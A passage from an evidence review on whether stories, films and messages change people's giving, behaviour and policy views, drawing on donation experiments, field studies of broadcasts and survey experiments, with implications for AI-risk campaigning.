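Half of the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. Among them, gifts in response to the girl fell to $1.36, while gifts in response to the figures barely changed, at $1.26. If professional training works the same way, it could make officials respond less to stories without making them respond more to data.

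But each of the four groups had only about 30 people, and later estimates are much smaller. In a meta-analysis of 41 studies, the average correlation between identifying victims and helping them was 0.05, or about 0.1 SD. Identifying a single victim increased help a little (a correlation of 0.10), but identifying a group seemed, if anything, to reduce it.

Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, tried to replicate Small and colleagues' result and found no support for it. According to the entry for *Sympathy and callousness* in the FLoRA Replication Atlas, a database of replications, identification explained essentially none of the variation between people, with an upper limit of 0.3 per cent. For two groups of equal size, that limit corresponds to about 0.11 SD. The replication is thus hard to reconcile with the original experiment, but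 quite compatible with the small average in the meta-analysis.

A second replication had a similar result. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated an influential 2005 experiment, this time with 2,003 participants. It found no evidence that people were more willing to contribute when a single victim was identified than when the victim was not.

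More evidence supports a related finding, that people help less as the number of victims grows. *Helping one or helping many?* is a meta-analysis of this pattern with 13,259 participants. The pattern might mean that a story about human extinction should concentrate on a few characters, although an appeal for a large group of children is very different from a story about everyone dying.

The failed replications are evidence against the idea that a name and a photograph are enough to increase donations. They matter less for Mamtha's story, because it has a sequence of events, a villain and a rescue.

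### How the choice of texts affects the results

The table compares the main experiments for which averages are available. The last column is calculated from the published figures, and the values for the contest are approximate.

| Experiment | Text | Share of prize pledged | Control group | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and McVey | Mamtha's story | 47% | 40% | 0.23 |
| Schwitzgebel and McVey | Singer-style argument | 42% | 40% | 0.06 |
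| Lindauer and colleagues | Photograph of Aisha | 46% | 36% | 0.29 |
| Lindauer and colleagues | Drowning-child argument | 42% | 36% | 0.19 |
| Contest, second round | Weakest finalist | 33% | 26% | 0.2 |
| Contest, second round | Winning argument | 40% | 26% | 0.4 |

Readers of the winning argument pledged an average of $3.98, one cent more than people who read about physics in the earlier experiment. The contest took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when many participants reported financial hardship, which may be why pledges were lower overall. A text's average pledge means little without the control group from the same experiment.

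The argument that failed was different from the ones that succeeded, so the results don't really contradict each other. Schwitzgebel and McVey's second experiment had 918 participants but only one story and one argument. It is fairly good evidence of how similar people would respond to those two texts, but weak evidence about stories and arguments in general.

The comparison also favoured the stories because the early arguments were not selected with similar care. Schwitzgebel and his co-authors chose their four stories after reading about 200 on the websites of charities, which have good reason to learn what makes people give. The stories that looked most promising usually featured children or teenagers and ended hopefully. In the contest, the organisers selected arguments too, first by their own judgement and then by a test on readers, and the chosen arguments raised donations.

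The texts also differ in ways mostly unrelated to plot. Kyle Thompson, commenting on Schwitzgebel's 2022 post, pointed out that the Singer-style argument addresses "you" and may feel like a scolding, whereas readers of Mamtha's story only watch someone else do good. The story also shows a charity succeeding, which answers the common worry that donations are wasted. The argument had been lengthened to match the story, and Lindauer suspected that some of the added text put people off, especially a line about the poor not being members of the reader's community.

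In a fairer test, both texts would describe the same child, charity and result, and differ only in whether they form a story. Rahmani and colleagues' 14 comparisons of messages with equivalent content come closer to this, and the stories' advantage in them was small enough to be due to chance. On the donation evidence, a campaigner who can't test texts first should probably choose a good story, though testing twenty arguments might turn up one that works just as well.

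### From a gift to a policy choice

All of these donations cost the donor money, but very little. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of receiving $10 who pledges an extra dollar gives up ten cents on average. The money is also a windfall, and laboratory research suggests that people are less generous with money they have earned, although Small and colleagues' participants did at least fill in a survey for their $5. These experiments don't show that a story could persuade an engineer to resign over safety, which would mean giving up a career that took years to build.

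In Lindauer and colleagues' experiment, 81 per cent of the control group gave something, compared with 83 to 87 per cent of the groups that saw an appeal. Most of the extra money therefore seems to have come from larger gifts, not from additional donors. Unlike gifts, which can be of any size, many policy choices are yes or no. A film that had a similar effect on legislators would make supporters of an AI bill more enthusiastic but win few new votes. It might still help, since an enthusiastic sponsor works harder.

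Participants also decide alone and within minutes of reading, whereas legislators usually vote in public, months after first hearing about an issue. The delay probably weakens a story's effect. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's 2024 post, a reader who teaches Singer's argument said it had persuaded several students to donate, but those he followed up with had stopped after the semester. He wondered whether a text that prompts a small gift now might even discourage a lasting commitment. Schwitzgebel agreed that it would be better to measure lifetime giving, if that were possible.

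The experimenters also do much of the work that officials have to do for themselves. They choose effective charities, explain what each one does and let participants give from $0 to $10. An official alarmed about AI must first find a policy that might work. Hardly anyone thinks that treating a child's eye infection makes the world worse, but some legislators argue that restricting AI would. Donors also spend their own money, while a legislator who restricts AI places most of the burden on other people, and may owe them better reasons than a story can provide.

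The difference that matters most for AI risk may be who benefits. Mamtha is a particular girl whom a charity has already rescued, so her story both arouses sympathy and shows that giving works. The people an AI safety law might save are unknown, and they will remain unknown even if the law succeeds, because nobody can identify who would have died in a catastrophe that was prevented. Advocates can tell the stories of people AI has already harmed, such as the targets of fake pornography, but a legislator moved by one of those stories would have good reason to write a bill about fake pornography rather than one about preventing a catastrophe.

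## Films and broadcasts in the field: sign-ups, purchases and behaviour

A film about climate change seems to have persuaded some viewers to pay for carbon reductions with their own money, without a researcher asking them to, even though nobody can name the people those reductions will protect, either. Field studies can record this kind of behaviour, which donation experiments with prize money cannot. Their weakness is that cinemas and broadcasters don't assign viewers at random, so researchers usually have to find a comparison group by using differences in how a film happened to reach people. These studies, too, concern the general public and subjects other than AI.

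### From cinema tickets to carbon offsets

In the documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*, which opened across the United States in June 2006, former vice president Al Gore presents the evidence for climate change and calls on viewers to act. In *The Al Gore Effect*, Jacobsen (2011) tested whether the film led people to buy carbon offsets, which are voluntary payments towards projects that reduce emissions, such as planting forests. The average purchase was about $103 and typically covered a year's emissions.

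Jacobsen obtained a list of the 1,389 zip codes where cinemas showed the film, and records of 12,902 offsets sold by one non-profit retailer, Carbonfund. He compared zip codes within 10 miles of a showing with those further away. People near the cinemas were richer and better educated, and bought more offsets even before the film, so a difference in purchases between the two groups would not be enough to show that the film had an effect. A rise from May to June would not be enough either, because offset sales were growing everywhere.

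He therefore compared how much purchases changed in each group, a method economists call difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the film, purchases in both groups would have changed at the same rate. Suppose purchases rise by 20 per cent in distant areas and by 80 per cent in nearby ones, from 100 to 180. Under that assumption, nearby purchases would have reached 120 without the film, so the film raised them by 50 per cent.

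Jacobsen's estimate was also about 50 per cent, for June and July combined. The number of extra purchases follows in a few steps:

1. Carbonfund sold 544 offsets in the nearby zip codes during those two months. If that was 1.5 times what it would otherwise have sold, the film accounts for about 180 of them. Jacobsen puts the figure at 182, worth $16,150.
2. Ticket sales of $24 million, at an average of $6.55 each, imply 3.7 million viewers. Carbonfund therefore made one extra sale for every 20,000 viewers or so.
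3. Carbonfund had at most 2.5 per cent of the retail market. If all its competitors had the same percentage rise, the film led to about 7,280 extra purchases nationally, or one for every 500 viewers.

On the most generous of these figures, extra spending on offsets came to about 17 cents per viewer. The total would have offset the annual emissions of roughly 5,500 of the more than 100 million American households.

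The estimate of 50 per cent is also imprecise. Jacobsen's more detailed model gives 45 per cent, and its test statistic implies a confidence interval from below 10 per cent to above 80 per cent. But several other results suggest that the film had an effect. The rise was larger within 5 miles of a showing than between 5 and 10 miles away, although that difference could be due to chance. The gap between nearby and distant areas returned to its usual size after about two months, as the film was leaving cinemas. Although the film was more likely to play in liberal areas, the effect was, if anything, larger in conservative ones.

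Signs of an effect were weaker in August and September, and absent by October. Purchases did not then fall below their usual level, as they would have if viewers had merely bought sooner than planned. Jacobsen found no second rise a year after the film's release, when the first offsets expired, and concludes that the viewers probably did not buy again.

That conclusion is less certain than the first one, because the market had grown. On Jacobsen's averages, the nearby zip codes bought about 900 offsets in a typical two months. If all 182 extra buyers had renewed, purchases would have risen by about 20 per cent, which is much harder to detect than a 50 per cent rise. Carbonfund also sent customers no specific reminder that their year was up, so some who were still interested may have forgotten to renew.

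Jacobsen suggests that the film may have mattered more through public opinion. In Pew Research Center polls, the share of Americans who believed human activity was warming the earth rose from 41 to 50 per cent between June and July 2006. But only about 2 per cent of people in the nearby areas saw the film. Even if all of them had changed their minds, that would explain no more than 2 of the 9 points. The rest would have to come from people who heard about the film without seeing it, from unrelated news or from polling error.

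### A reality show and the teenage birth rate

The economists Kearney and Levine estimated that *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality show about teenage mothers, and its spin-offs reduced births to American teenagers by 4.3 per cent between July 2009 and December 2010. This would be about a quarter of the total fall in that period, and a much more important change in people's lives than buying an offset.

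MTV broadcast the show everywhere at once, so there were no distant areas to serve as a control group. Kearney and Levine instead compared local television markets by how much young people there had watched MTV in the year before the show began. If the show reduced births, births should have fallen faster in markets where young people already watched a lot of MTV.

Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, argue that births in these places were already changing at different rates. Teenage births were falling by 1.9 per cent a year among non-Hispanic white Americans, 2.9 per cent among non-Hispanic black Americans and 6.3 per cent among Hispanic Americans. On average, 20 per cent of women were black in the markets that watched the most MTV, compared with 8 per cent in the markets that watched the least. Births could therefore have fallen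 at different rates in these markets even without the show.

When Jaeger and colleagues allowed trends to vary with each market's ethnic composition and unemployment, the estimated effect shrank to about a tenth of its original size and was no longer statistically significant. As a placebo test, they applied the same method to years before the show existed and found an "effect" there too. They also point out that Kearney and Levine's results show no effect among black and Hispanic teenagers, even though these groups watched the show at least as much as white teenagers.

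Kearney and Levine (2016) had already answered an earlier version of this critique in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*. They argued that the trends were parallel in the years they studied, 2005 to 2010, and that a false result in one earlier period does not rule out a sudden change when the show began. They also said their findings held under almost all of the critics' alternative methods. After reading the 2018 version, Kearney and Levine (2018) still argued that the show had reduced births.

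They are right that a failed placebo test from an earlier period isn't decisive. But the estimate nearly disappears after a reasonable adjustment for ethnicity and unemployment, so the claim that a television show changed behaviour is best treated as unproven.

Jacobsen's estimate held up better in a similar test. When he let nearby and distant areas follow different trends and adjusted for differences in income, education and population density, the film's estimated effect fell only to about 40 per cent. With all these adjustments at once, the estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

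### Organ donors in a single evening

Broadcasts about organ donation have produced much more sudden changes. On 7 February 2019 the BBC series *Hospital* told several true stories of donation, including one about a woman pregnant with twins who hoped to donate tissue from the twin who could not survive. During the hour-long episode and the hour after it, 1,391 people signed up online as organ donors, compared with 60 in the same period the day before, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ donation on BBC ‘Hospital’ leads to huge increase in sign-ups* (2019).

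Sign-ups rose 23-fold within two hours. Comparing one day with the next is usually a poor way to establish a cause, but it is hard to think of anything other than the programme that could explain most of a rise this large and fast. The agency's publicity may have helped, since some sign-ups came through its social media channels.

In March 2007, an episode of the American programme *Extreme Makeover: Home Edition* showed a team building a house for a family who had lost their home in a fire and then a son in a car accident. His mother had donated his organs, and in the episode the family met the student who had received his heart. *Americans Respond to “Extreme Makeover” Episode by Increasing Donor Pledges*, from HRSA, the US health agency that oversees transplants, gives figures for several states. California had 327 online donor registrations that Sunday, against an average of 75 on the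 previous five Sundays. Michigan's registrations rose from 30 or 40 a day to 187, and then to 208 the following day.

The figures imply just under 900 extra registrations across California, Michigan, New York and Oklahoma over one or two days. HRSA also reports 1,238 "hits" on Ohio's registration system, but a hit may be only a visit to the site, so this figure measures engagement rather than new donors.

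Registering took these viewers a few minutes and required nothing more of them during their lifetimes. Some had probably meant to do it for years. Both agencies also promote the cause, and would have had little reason to issue a press release about an episode that changed nothing. These figures show that a story can prompt a rush of sign-ups, but not how often that happens.

Other claims about organ donation are weaker than they appear. Donate Life Virginia's *Lights, camera, transplant! A mission to help Hollywood get organ donation right* quotes a campaigner who credits a television drama with a 6 per cent rise in donor registrations nationwide. Her evidence is that nothing else happened that year to explain the rise. Donor Alliance reports what appears to be the same 6 per cent as a rise in the public's *willingness* to register, which is a different outcome. TheWrap's *‘The Pitt’ Boosts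 Organ Donation Sign-Ups and End-of-Life Conversations Among Viewers* reports a survey about a hospital drama, but its 26.9 per cent figure is for looking up information about donation, not for signing up.

Even a well-designed trial can't show whether a film changes behaviour if researchers measure only intentions. In a trial with 365 Hispanic residents of New York, summarised in *Transplant Trial Watch*, half the participants watched an emotional video about organ donation before a survey and half watched it afterwards. Those who watched it first had about twice the odds of saying they would register as donors. For example, if 40 per cent of the others said they would register, about 58 per cent of those who saw the video first would have said so. The researchers did not check how many people in either group went on to register.

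### Plastic packaging after *Blue Planet II*

*Blue Planet II*, a nature series that drew attention to plastic in the oceans, has one of the strongest reputations of any programme for changing behaviour. Rapid Transition Alliance's *The Attenborough effect and the downfall of plastics* cites a survey in which 88 per cent of British respondents said they had changed their behaviour since watching it. But people may exaggerate how much they have changed, and the survey figure has no control group.

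Dunn, Mills and Veríssimo randomly assigned participants to watch either *Blue Planet II* or the earlier series *The Blue Planet*, according to the University of Oxford's *Evaluating the impact of Blue Planet II on viewers' plastic consumption behaviours*. Imperial College London's *‘Blue Planet II’ may not have caused a change in plastic preference* reports that they then observed whether people chose snacks in plastic or paper packaging. The newer series did not reduce people's preference for plastic.

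The experiment is better evidence than the survey, but it had only 150 participants. If the groups were equal in size and about half the control group chose paper, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of 23 percentage points or more. The result is evidence against a dramatic change in behaviour, but the series could have influenced one viewer in ten without the experiment detecting it.

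In Circular Online's *‘Blue Planet II’ may not have caused a change in plastic consumption*, Dunn suggests that the series may have had a wider influence by getting people to talk about plastic and making the subject "more politically palatable". The experiment could not have detected this, since public conversation would have reached both groups. The idea is reasonable but needs separate evidence, and a campaigner could make the same claim about any film that failed to change its viewers' behaviour.

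### Why some broadcasts led to action

The studies differ in method as well as in the behaviour they recorded, as the table shows.

| Programme | Comparison | Result | Period | Cost of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Inconvenient Truth* | Changes in areas near and far from cinemas | About 50% more offsets bought | Clear for two months | About $100 |
| *16 and Pregnant* | Changes in areas with more and less MTV viewing | 4.3% fewer teenage births, disputed | 18 months studied | Continuing effort in private life |
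| *Hospital* | Same hours on the previous day | 1,391 donor sign-ups against 60 | Two hours counted | A few minutes |
| *Extreme Makeover* | Usual daily numbers | Four to eight times as many sign-ups in three large states | Up to two days counted | A few minutes |
| *Blue Planet II* | Random assignment to a newer or older series | No detectable change in snack choice | Observed in the experiment | Almost nothing |

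Convenience may help explain the successes, since someone moved by *Hospital* could register on her phone immediately. But it can't be the whole explanation, because choosing a paper packet is even easier and *Blue Planet II* had no detectable effect on that choice.

How much the act depends on the concern that the film raises may matter more. Jacobsen chose to study offsets because people buy them mainly out of worry about the climate. People choose a snack mostly for its taste, which greater concern about plastic may not outweigh. Household electricity use also depends on many things besides concern. If 2 per cent of an area's residents saw Gore's film and each cut their use by 10 per cent, the area's total would fall by only 0.2 per cent, which Jacobsen says would be too small to detect. Some films that appear to have failed may therefore have had real effects that were too small to measure.

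It also helps if people need to act only once. The feeling that *Hospital* aroused may have faded within a week, but the viewers who registered that evening stayed registered. Someone who wants to avoid plastic has to remember to every time they shop. An offset falls between these cases because it lasts a year and then requires a new decision.

The evidence on repeated exposure is poor. The clearest effects in this section came from one film and two single episodes, while the main claim for a long-running show, about *16 and Pregnant*, is disputed. In theory, a series should change behaviour more than a single film, because viewers return to its characters and message many times. Repetition may also be necessary for changing habits, which none of the successful broadcasts had to do.

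Viewers may also be more likely to do something if they have seen a character do it. The abstract of a survey of viewers of four American dramas, quoted in the blog post *How do you get more people to become organ donors?*, reports that non-donors were more likely to decide to donate if the drama openly encouraged it and characters described how they had become donors. However, people chose which dramas to watch and reported their own decisions. Some viewers apparently act without instructions, since Gore's film seems to have increased purchases of offsets even though its closing suggestions, which included changing a light bulb, driving less and planting a tree, did not feature them.

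### What viewers of an AI film can do

The Center for Humane Technology suggests that people who have watched *The AI Doc* read a report on policy, join the Human Movement or make a donation. These acts meet several of the conditions because they are quick and familiar, viewers can do them online as soon as the film ends, and people are unlikely to do them unless they care about AI.

Someone who registers as an organ donor has done most of what a donation campaign wants from her, but joining the Human Movement does not make any AI system safer. The movement's principles include internationally agreed limits on AI and a legal duty of care for companies, which ordinary viewers can't adopt themselves. Their sign-ups matter only if the movement later turns them into letters, votes or money that influence someone with the power to decide.

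The Center for Humane Technology's page for viewers does not give the number of people who have joined or donated. Even a total would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people were joining before the film and how many joined because of the AI incidents that followed it. Jacobsen's method could partly solve this problem. *The AI Doc* played in cinemas before it was available for streaming, so the campaign could compare changes in sign-ups near those cinemas with changes further away. It would need the date and postcode of each sign-up, and could only use the weeks before streaming began.

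Jacobsen's figures also suggest what a campaign might expect. If a million people watched an AI film and one in 500 took a comparably expensive step, 2,000 people would act, which could give a small organisation a useful base of donors. But if every member of the US Congress watched the film and responded at the same rate, only about one would act.

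## Experiments on the public with stories about AI and other distant risks

Most people who watch a film about AI risk have never experienced anything like the harm it warns about. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people take a distant risk more seriously after writing a story in which it disrupts their own lives. The participants, like those in the other experiments below, were members of the public, not officials or AI lab staff.

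### Writing a story about your own life

The As-If Machine is a web application that uses a language model to help people write. It works in four steps:

1. A participant answers questions about her circumstances and daily routine.
2. The program writes an opening scene, based on her answers, in which something goes wrong on an ordinary day.
3. It predicts how the event would affect her and arranges the effects into a plot, which guides its later suggestions.
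4. She continues the story. When she pauses, the program suggests a few words, which she can accept or ignore.

Participants accepted about one in six of the program's suggestions. It mostly offered physical details and left the feelings to participants, because early testers had objected to being told what they felt.

The first experiment involved 1,007 American adults. One group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait for a medical specialist, caused by cuts to government training grants. A second group read a story about a girl whose cancer disappeared after a new treatment, and a third used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment used the same design with 894 people. The first group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites, and the reading group read about a similar attack in a scenario from a NATO workshop.

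Both experiments measured people's attitudes to policy and their psychological closeness to the risk, meaning how relevant it felt to their own lives. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations (SDs). The last two rows are calculated from the published figures.

| Comparison | Outcome | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing own story, against reading a story | Closeness | 0.36 | 0.38 |
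| Writing own story, against reading a story | Policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Writing own story, against unrelated writing | Closeness | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Writing own story, against unrelated writing | Policy attitudes | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Reading a story, against unrelated writing | Closeness | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Reading a story, against unrelated writing | Policy attitudes | −0.06 | 0.12 |

The program made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount. It had a large effect on attitudes to satellite security but a small one on attitudes to science funding, where the difference from unrelated writing could be due to chance.

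The last two rows are the most relevant to campaigners, who usually tell everyone the same story. Reading a story made each risk feel about half a standard deviation closer than unrelated writing did, but neither story had a clear effect on policy attitudes. If a film about AI works the same way, viewers may say the danger feels closer without changing their views on regulation.

Ashkinaze and colleagues did not measure any action that required a sacrifice from participants. The closest measure was a question about voting against a candidate who had cut funding for satellite security. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had written their own story averaged 72, compared with 62 for those who had read one. Participants answered immediately after the task, and few of them will ever face that choice in an election.

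### Why feeling close to a risk may not change policy views

Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people's opinions on science funding were more settled than their opinions on satellite security. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in people's views on it. In the first experiment, attitudes moved only among people who said they knew little about science funding. But the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were, so some other difference between the topics could explain the different results.

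The two experiments asked different questions. In the first, one of the two attitude questions asked how much American science had benefited the participant over the past decade. Imagining a long future wait for a doctor gives no reason to change that answer, and the average answer was practically the same as after writing about something unrelated. The second experiment asked seven questions about importance, spending and voting. The researchers considered whether these seven questions matched the story better, and concluded that this did not explain the gap.

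A personal story can also distract people from the policy. In 13 per cent of the substantive complaints about the first task, participants said they got absorbed in a personal predicament and lost sight of science funding. Other participants accepted that waits can be long but doubted that funding cuts cause them. To support a policy, people have to believe it would prevent the harm, and a vivid account of the harm may give them no reason to think so.

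Neither topic was AI risk, and it is hard to say which one AI risk resembles more. Few people have thought through what an AI catastrophe would involve, which suggests that their views could change as they did on satellites. But AI has been in the news far more than satellite security, and a legislator who works on AI bills probably has a settled position. A story might still change her mind, since the satellite story also changed attitudes among people who knew more about the subject, by 0.47 SD compared with reading.

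An AI catastrophe may also be harder to picture as part of an ordinary day than a satellite attack, which people can easily imagine stopping their card payments. Even so, the most common complaint about the satellite story was that it was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

### An evening about human extinction

In March 2026, about 180 people attended an event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then spent 35 minutes asking him questions and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the same survey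 before and after the event.

Respondents twice estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move from the midpoint of one range to the midpoint of another. Most people gave the same answer both times. The share who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

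People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Prior knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

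Ten self-described experts are too few to show that AI professionals are hard to frighten, though the result might suggest it. The question about prior knowledge also came only after the event, so people who had just heard several new arguments might well have underestimated how much they knew before.

The study had no control group, but this matters less than it would in a study lasting several months, because little else was likely to change anyone's mind about AI in an hour. A bigger problem is that forty people completed only the first survey. If some of them left unimpressed, the results would overstate how much the whole audience was persuaded. Those who stayed may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. The audience was also unusual, since 93 per cent already agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

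Kestin and Soares did not measure behaviour, so we don't know whether anyone in the audience later gave money or wrote to a politician. The event was also mainly argument and discussion, so the result is evidence that an hour spent on the case for AI risk can raise concern in a receptive audience, but not that a story can.

### Killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse the campaigners of exploiting fears that people picked up from films such as *The Terminator*. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans, which they describe in Good Authority. They gave every respondent a list of popular science-fiction films and series and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered this before the questions about weapons and half afterwards.

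Reminding people of the films first did not significantly change their views of the weapons, and neither did using the phrase "killer robots". In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that the phrase did not affect support for a campaign to ban the weapons.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is only a correlation, since people who already distrust machines may enjoy films in which machines turn on their makers. The opposition was stronger when the film questions came first, but this finding applies to a small group of fans.

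The experiment was also a weak test of stories because participants didn't watch any films during it. A list of titles may not bring back much of what a film made someone feel. If the films had already changed people's views years earlier, both halves of the sample would share that effect, so comparing them could not reveal it.

In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz reports that public support for these weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. He gave people a reason, whereas Young and Carpenter gave them only a name or a reminder, so the two results do not show that arguments persuade better than stories. Both studies measured opinions rather than actions.

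### Do alarming stories crowd out other concerns?

Some critics think that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar worry. One said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

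Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract people in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly American and the rest British. Each participant read five headlines with short introductions, all on one topic: existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. The headlines had no characters or plot, so they are narratives only in the broad sense.

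The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose slightly. Only the second experiment showed a sign that the headlines crowded out concern about present harms, with readers rating the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

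*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a commentary on the study, treats it as evidence that one worry about AI does not usually displace another. That seems right for private worry, since people can rate every risk as serious without having to choose between them. But the critics are mostly concerned with scarcer things, such as research money, newspaper space and legislators' time. A committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the year to rogue systems holds none on biased hiring software, even if every member is equally worried about both.

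An experiment could get closer to this by giving people a fixed budget to divide between the two kinds of risk. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank the risks and included signing a petition among their 19 outcomes, but they base their conclusion on ratings. Their study is good evidence that frightening headlines don't make the public indifferent to present harms, but it can't show how those headlines affect a legislature's agenda.

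### Which messages people choose, and what they sign

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that campaigners should recruit people by talking about jobs and children instead of telling alarming stories. The researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last.

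One message, which the researchers class as storytelling, describes someone who finds AI helpful as a therapist but ends up unsure what is real. It did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. This is the closest any of these AI studies comes to comparing a story with a plain claim. But the story is one sentence long, with no scene and hardly any character, so its failure is weak evidence of how a film or novel would do.

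The method also forces people to choose between messages, so a message about jobs could rank above one about extinction even if both persuade people, or if neither does. People may also misjudge what moves them, as the readers' ratings in Schwitzgebel's donation contest suggested. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. They ran the test before the AI incidents of 2026, and it measured preferences between messages, not action that requires sacrifice.

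For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from an invented politician about the effect of AI and automation on the economy and jobs, and others read nothing. Everyone could then act by choosing one of three petitions to support and following a link at the end of the survey to sign it on Change.org.

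The pessimistic statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, but it had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that willingness by about 3 points. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, they found no remaining effect on policy views.

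Across the sample, almost 43 per cent of people said they would sign a petition, and around 3 per cent did. Only about one in 14 of those who said they would sign went through with it, although signing was free and the link was in front of them. The researchers could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment cannot show whether any statement changed actual signing. It does show how much people's stated intentions can overstate what they do, even for an act far easier than sponsoring a bill or leaving a job.

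### Fear and fatalism

Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss a message about extinction instead of acting on it. They think readers find scenarios such as *AI 2027* unrealistic partly because people underestimate exponential growth. Both ideas come from research on other subjects, and the authors acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that their explanation holds for AI.

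Another worry is fatalism, where people believe the warning but decide that nothing can be done. The most relevant experiment is a master's project at Oxford, reported by Johanna in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about AI catastrophe. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

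The frightening article raised the share of people who called the risk extremely high from 2 to 9 per cent, and it had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Its readers were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks. This suggests that fear did not make them fatalistic, since fatalism should have reduced those intentions.

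All three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator. Average support was highest after the hopeful one, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. If the hopeful article's advantage is real, it seems to come partly from readers finding the article more credible and expecting regulation to work better. Campaigners who frighten people may therefore be wise to include a plausible remedy. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone and measured intentions, which should probably be discounted heavily given the petition figures.

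The other evidence against fatalism is weaker. The Harvard audience became more convinced that AI risk should be a priority after an hour-long session on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement did not make people less likely to sign a petition, but the statement was about jobs, a problem people need not see as hopeless.

All these researchers looked for an immediate reaction to a single message, but despair may take months of repeated warnings to develop. Their questions could also fail to detect despair in professionals. An engineer who is sure some company will build dangerous AI whatever she does may see no point in resigning, yet on the Harvard survey she could still give a high probability of catastrophe and strongly agree that preventing it should be a global priority.

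## Survey experiments on politicians and officials

Politicians judge evidence as part of their job, so they might respond to a story differently from donors or film audiences. Researchers can test this with survey experiments if enough politicians agree to take part. The experiments below concern hospitals, childcare, obesity and similar subjects, not AI. They measure ratings, memory and stated intentions rather than professional decisions.

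### One patient against the complaint rate

Cruz invited about 2,700 elected officials in Chile to take part, from local councillors to senators, and received about 300 usable responses. In his main experiment, respondents read about Jorge, who had just had treatment at his local public hospital. Half read that the staff had treated Jorge badly and that he would never go back, but that only about 1 per cent of users complained. The other half read that his experience was excellent, but that about 20 per cent of users complained.

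On a scale from 1 to 10, the first group rated the hospital 4.3 and the second group 6.8, so the politicians gave the higher rating to the hospital with twenty times the complaint rate. The gap is roughly one standard deviation, calculated from Cruz's regression results. That is about three times the average effect of stories on attitudes in the meta-analyses, but those compare a story with no story. Cruz compared an excellent experience with a very bad one.

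Cruz concludes that the politicians relied on the story and largely ignored the statistic. The result supports the first claim better than the second. Each group received one piece of good news and one piece of bad news, so the gap of 2.5 points is the story's effect minus the statistic's effect. Suppose that replacing the bad story with the good one raises the rating by S points, and that cutting complaints from 20 to 1 per cent raises it by D points. If the two effects simply add up, then:

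S − D = 2.5

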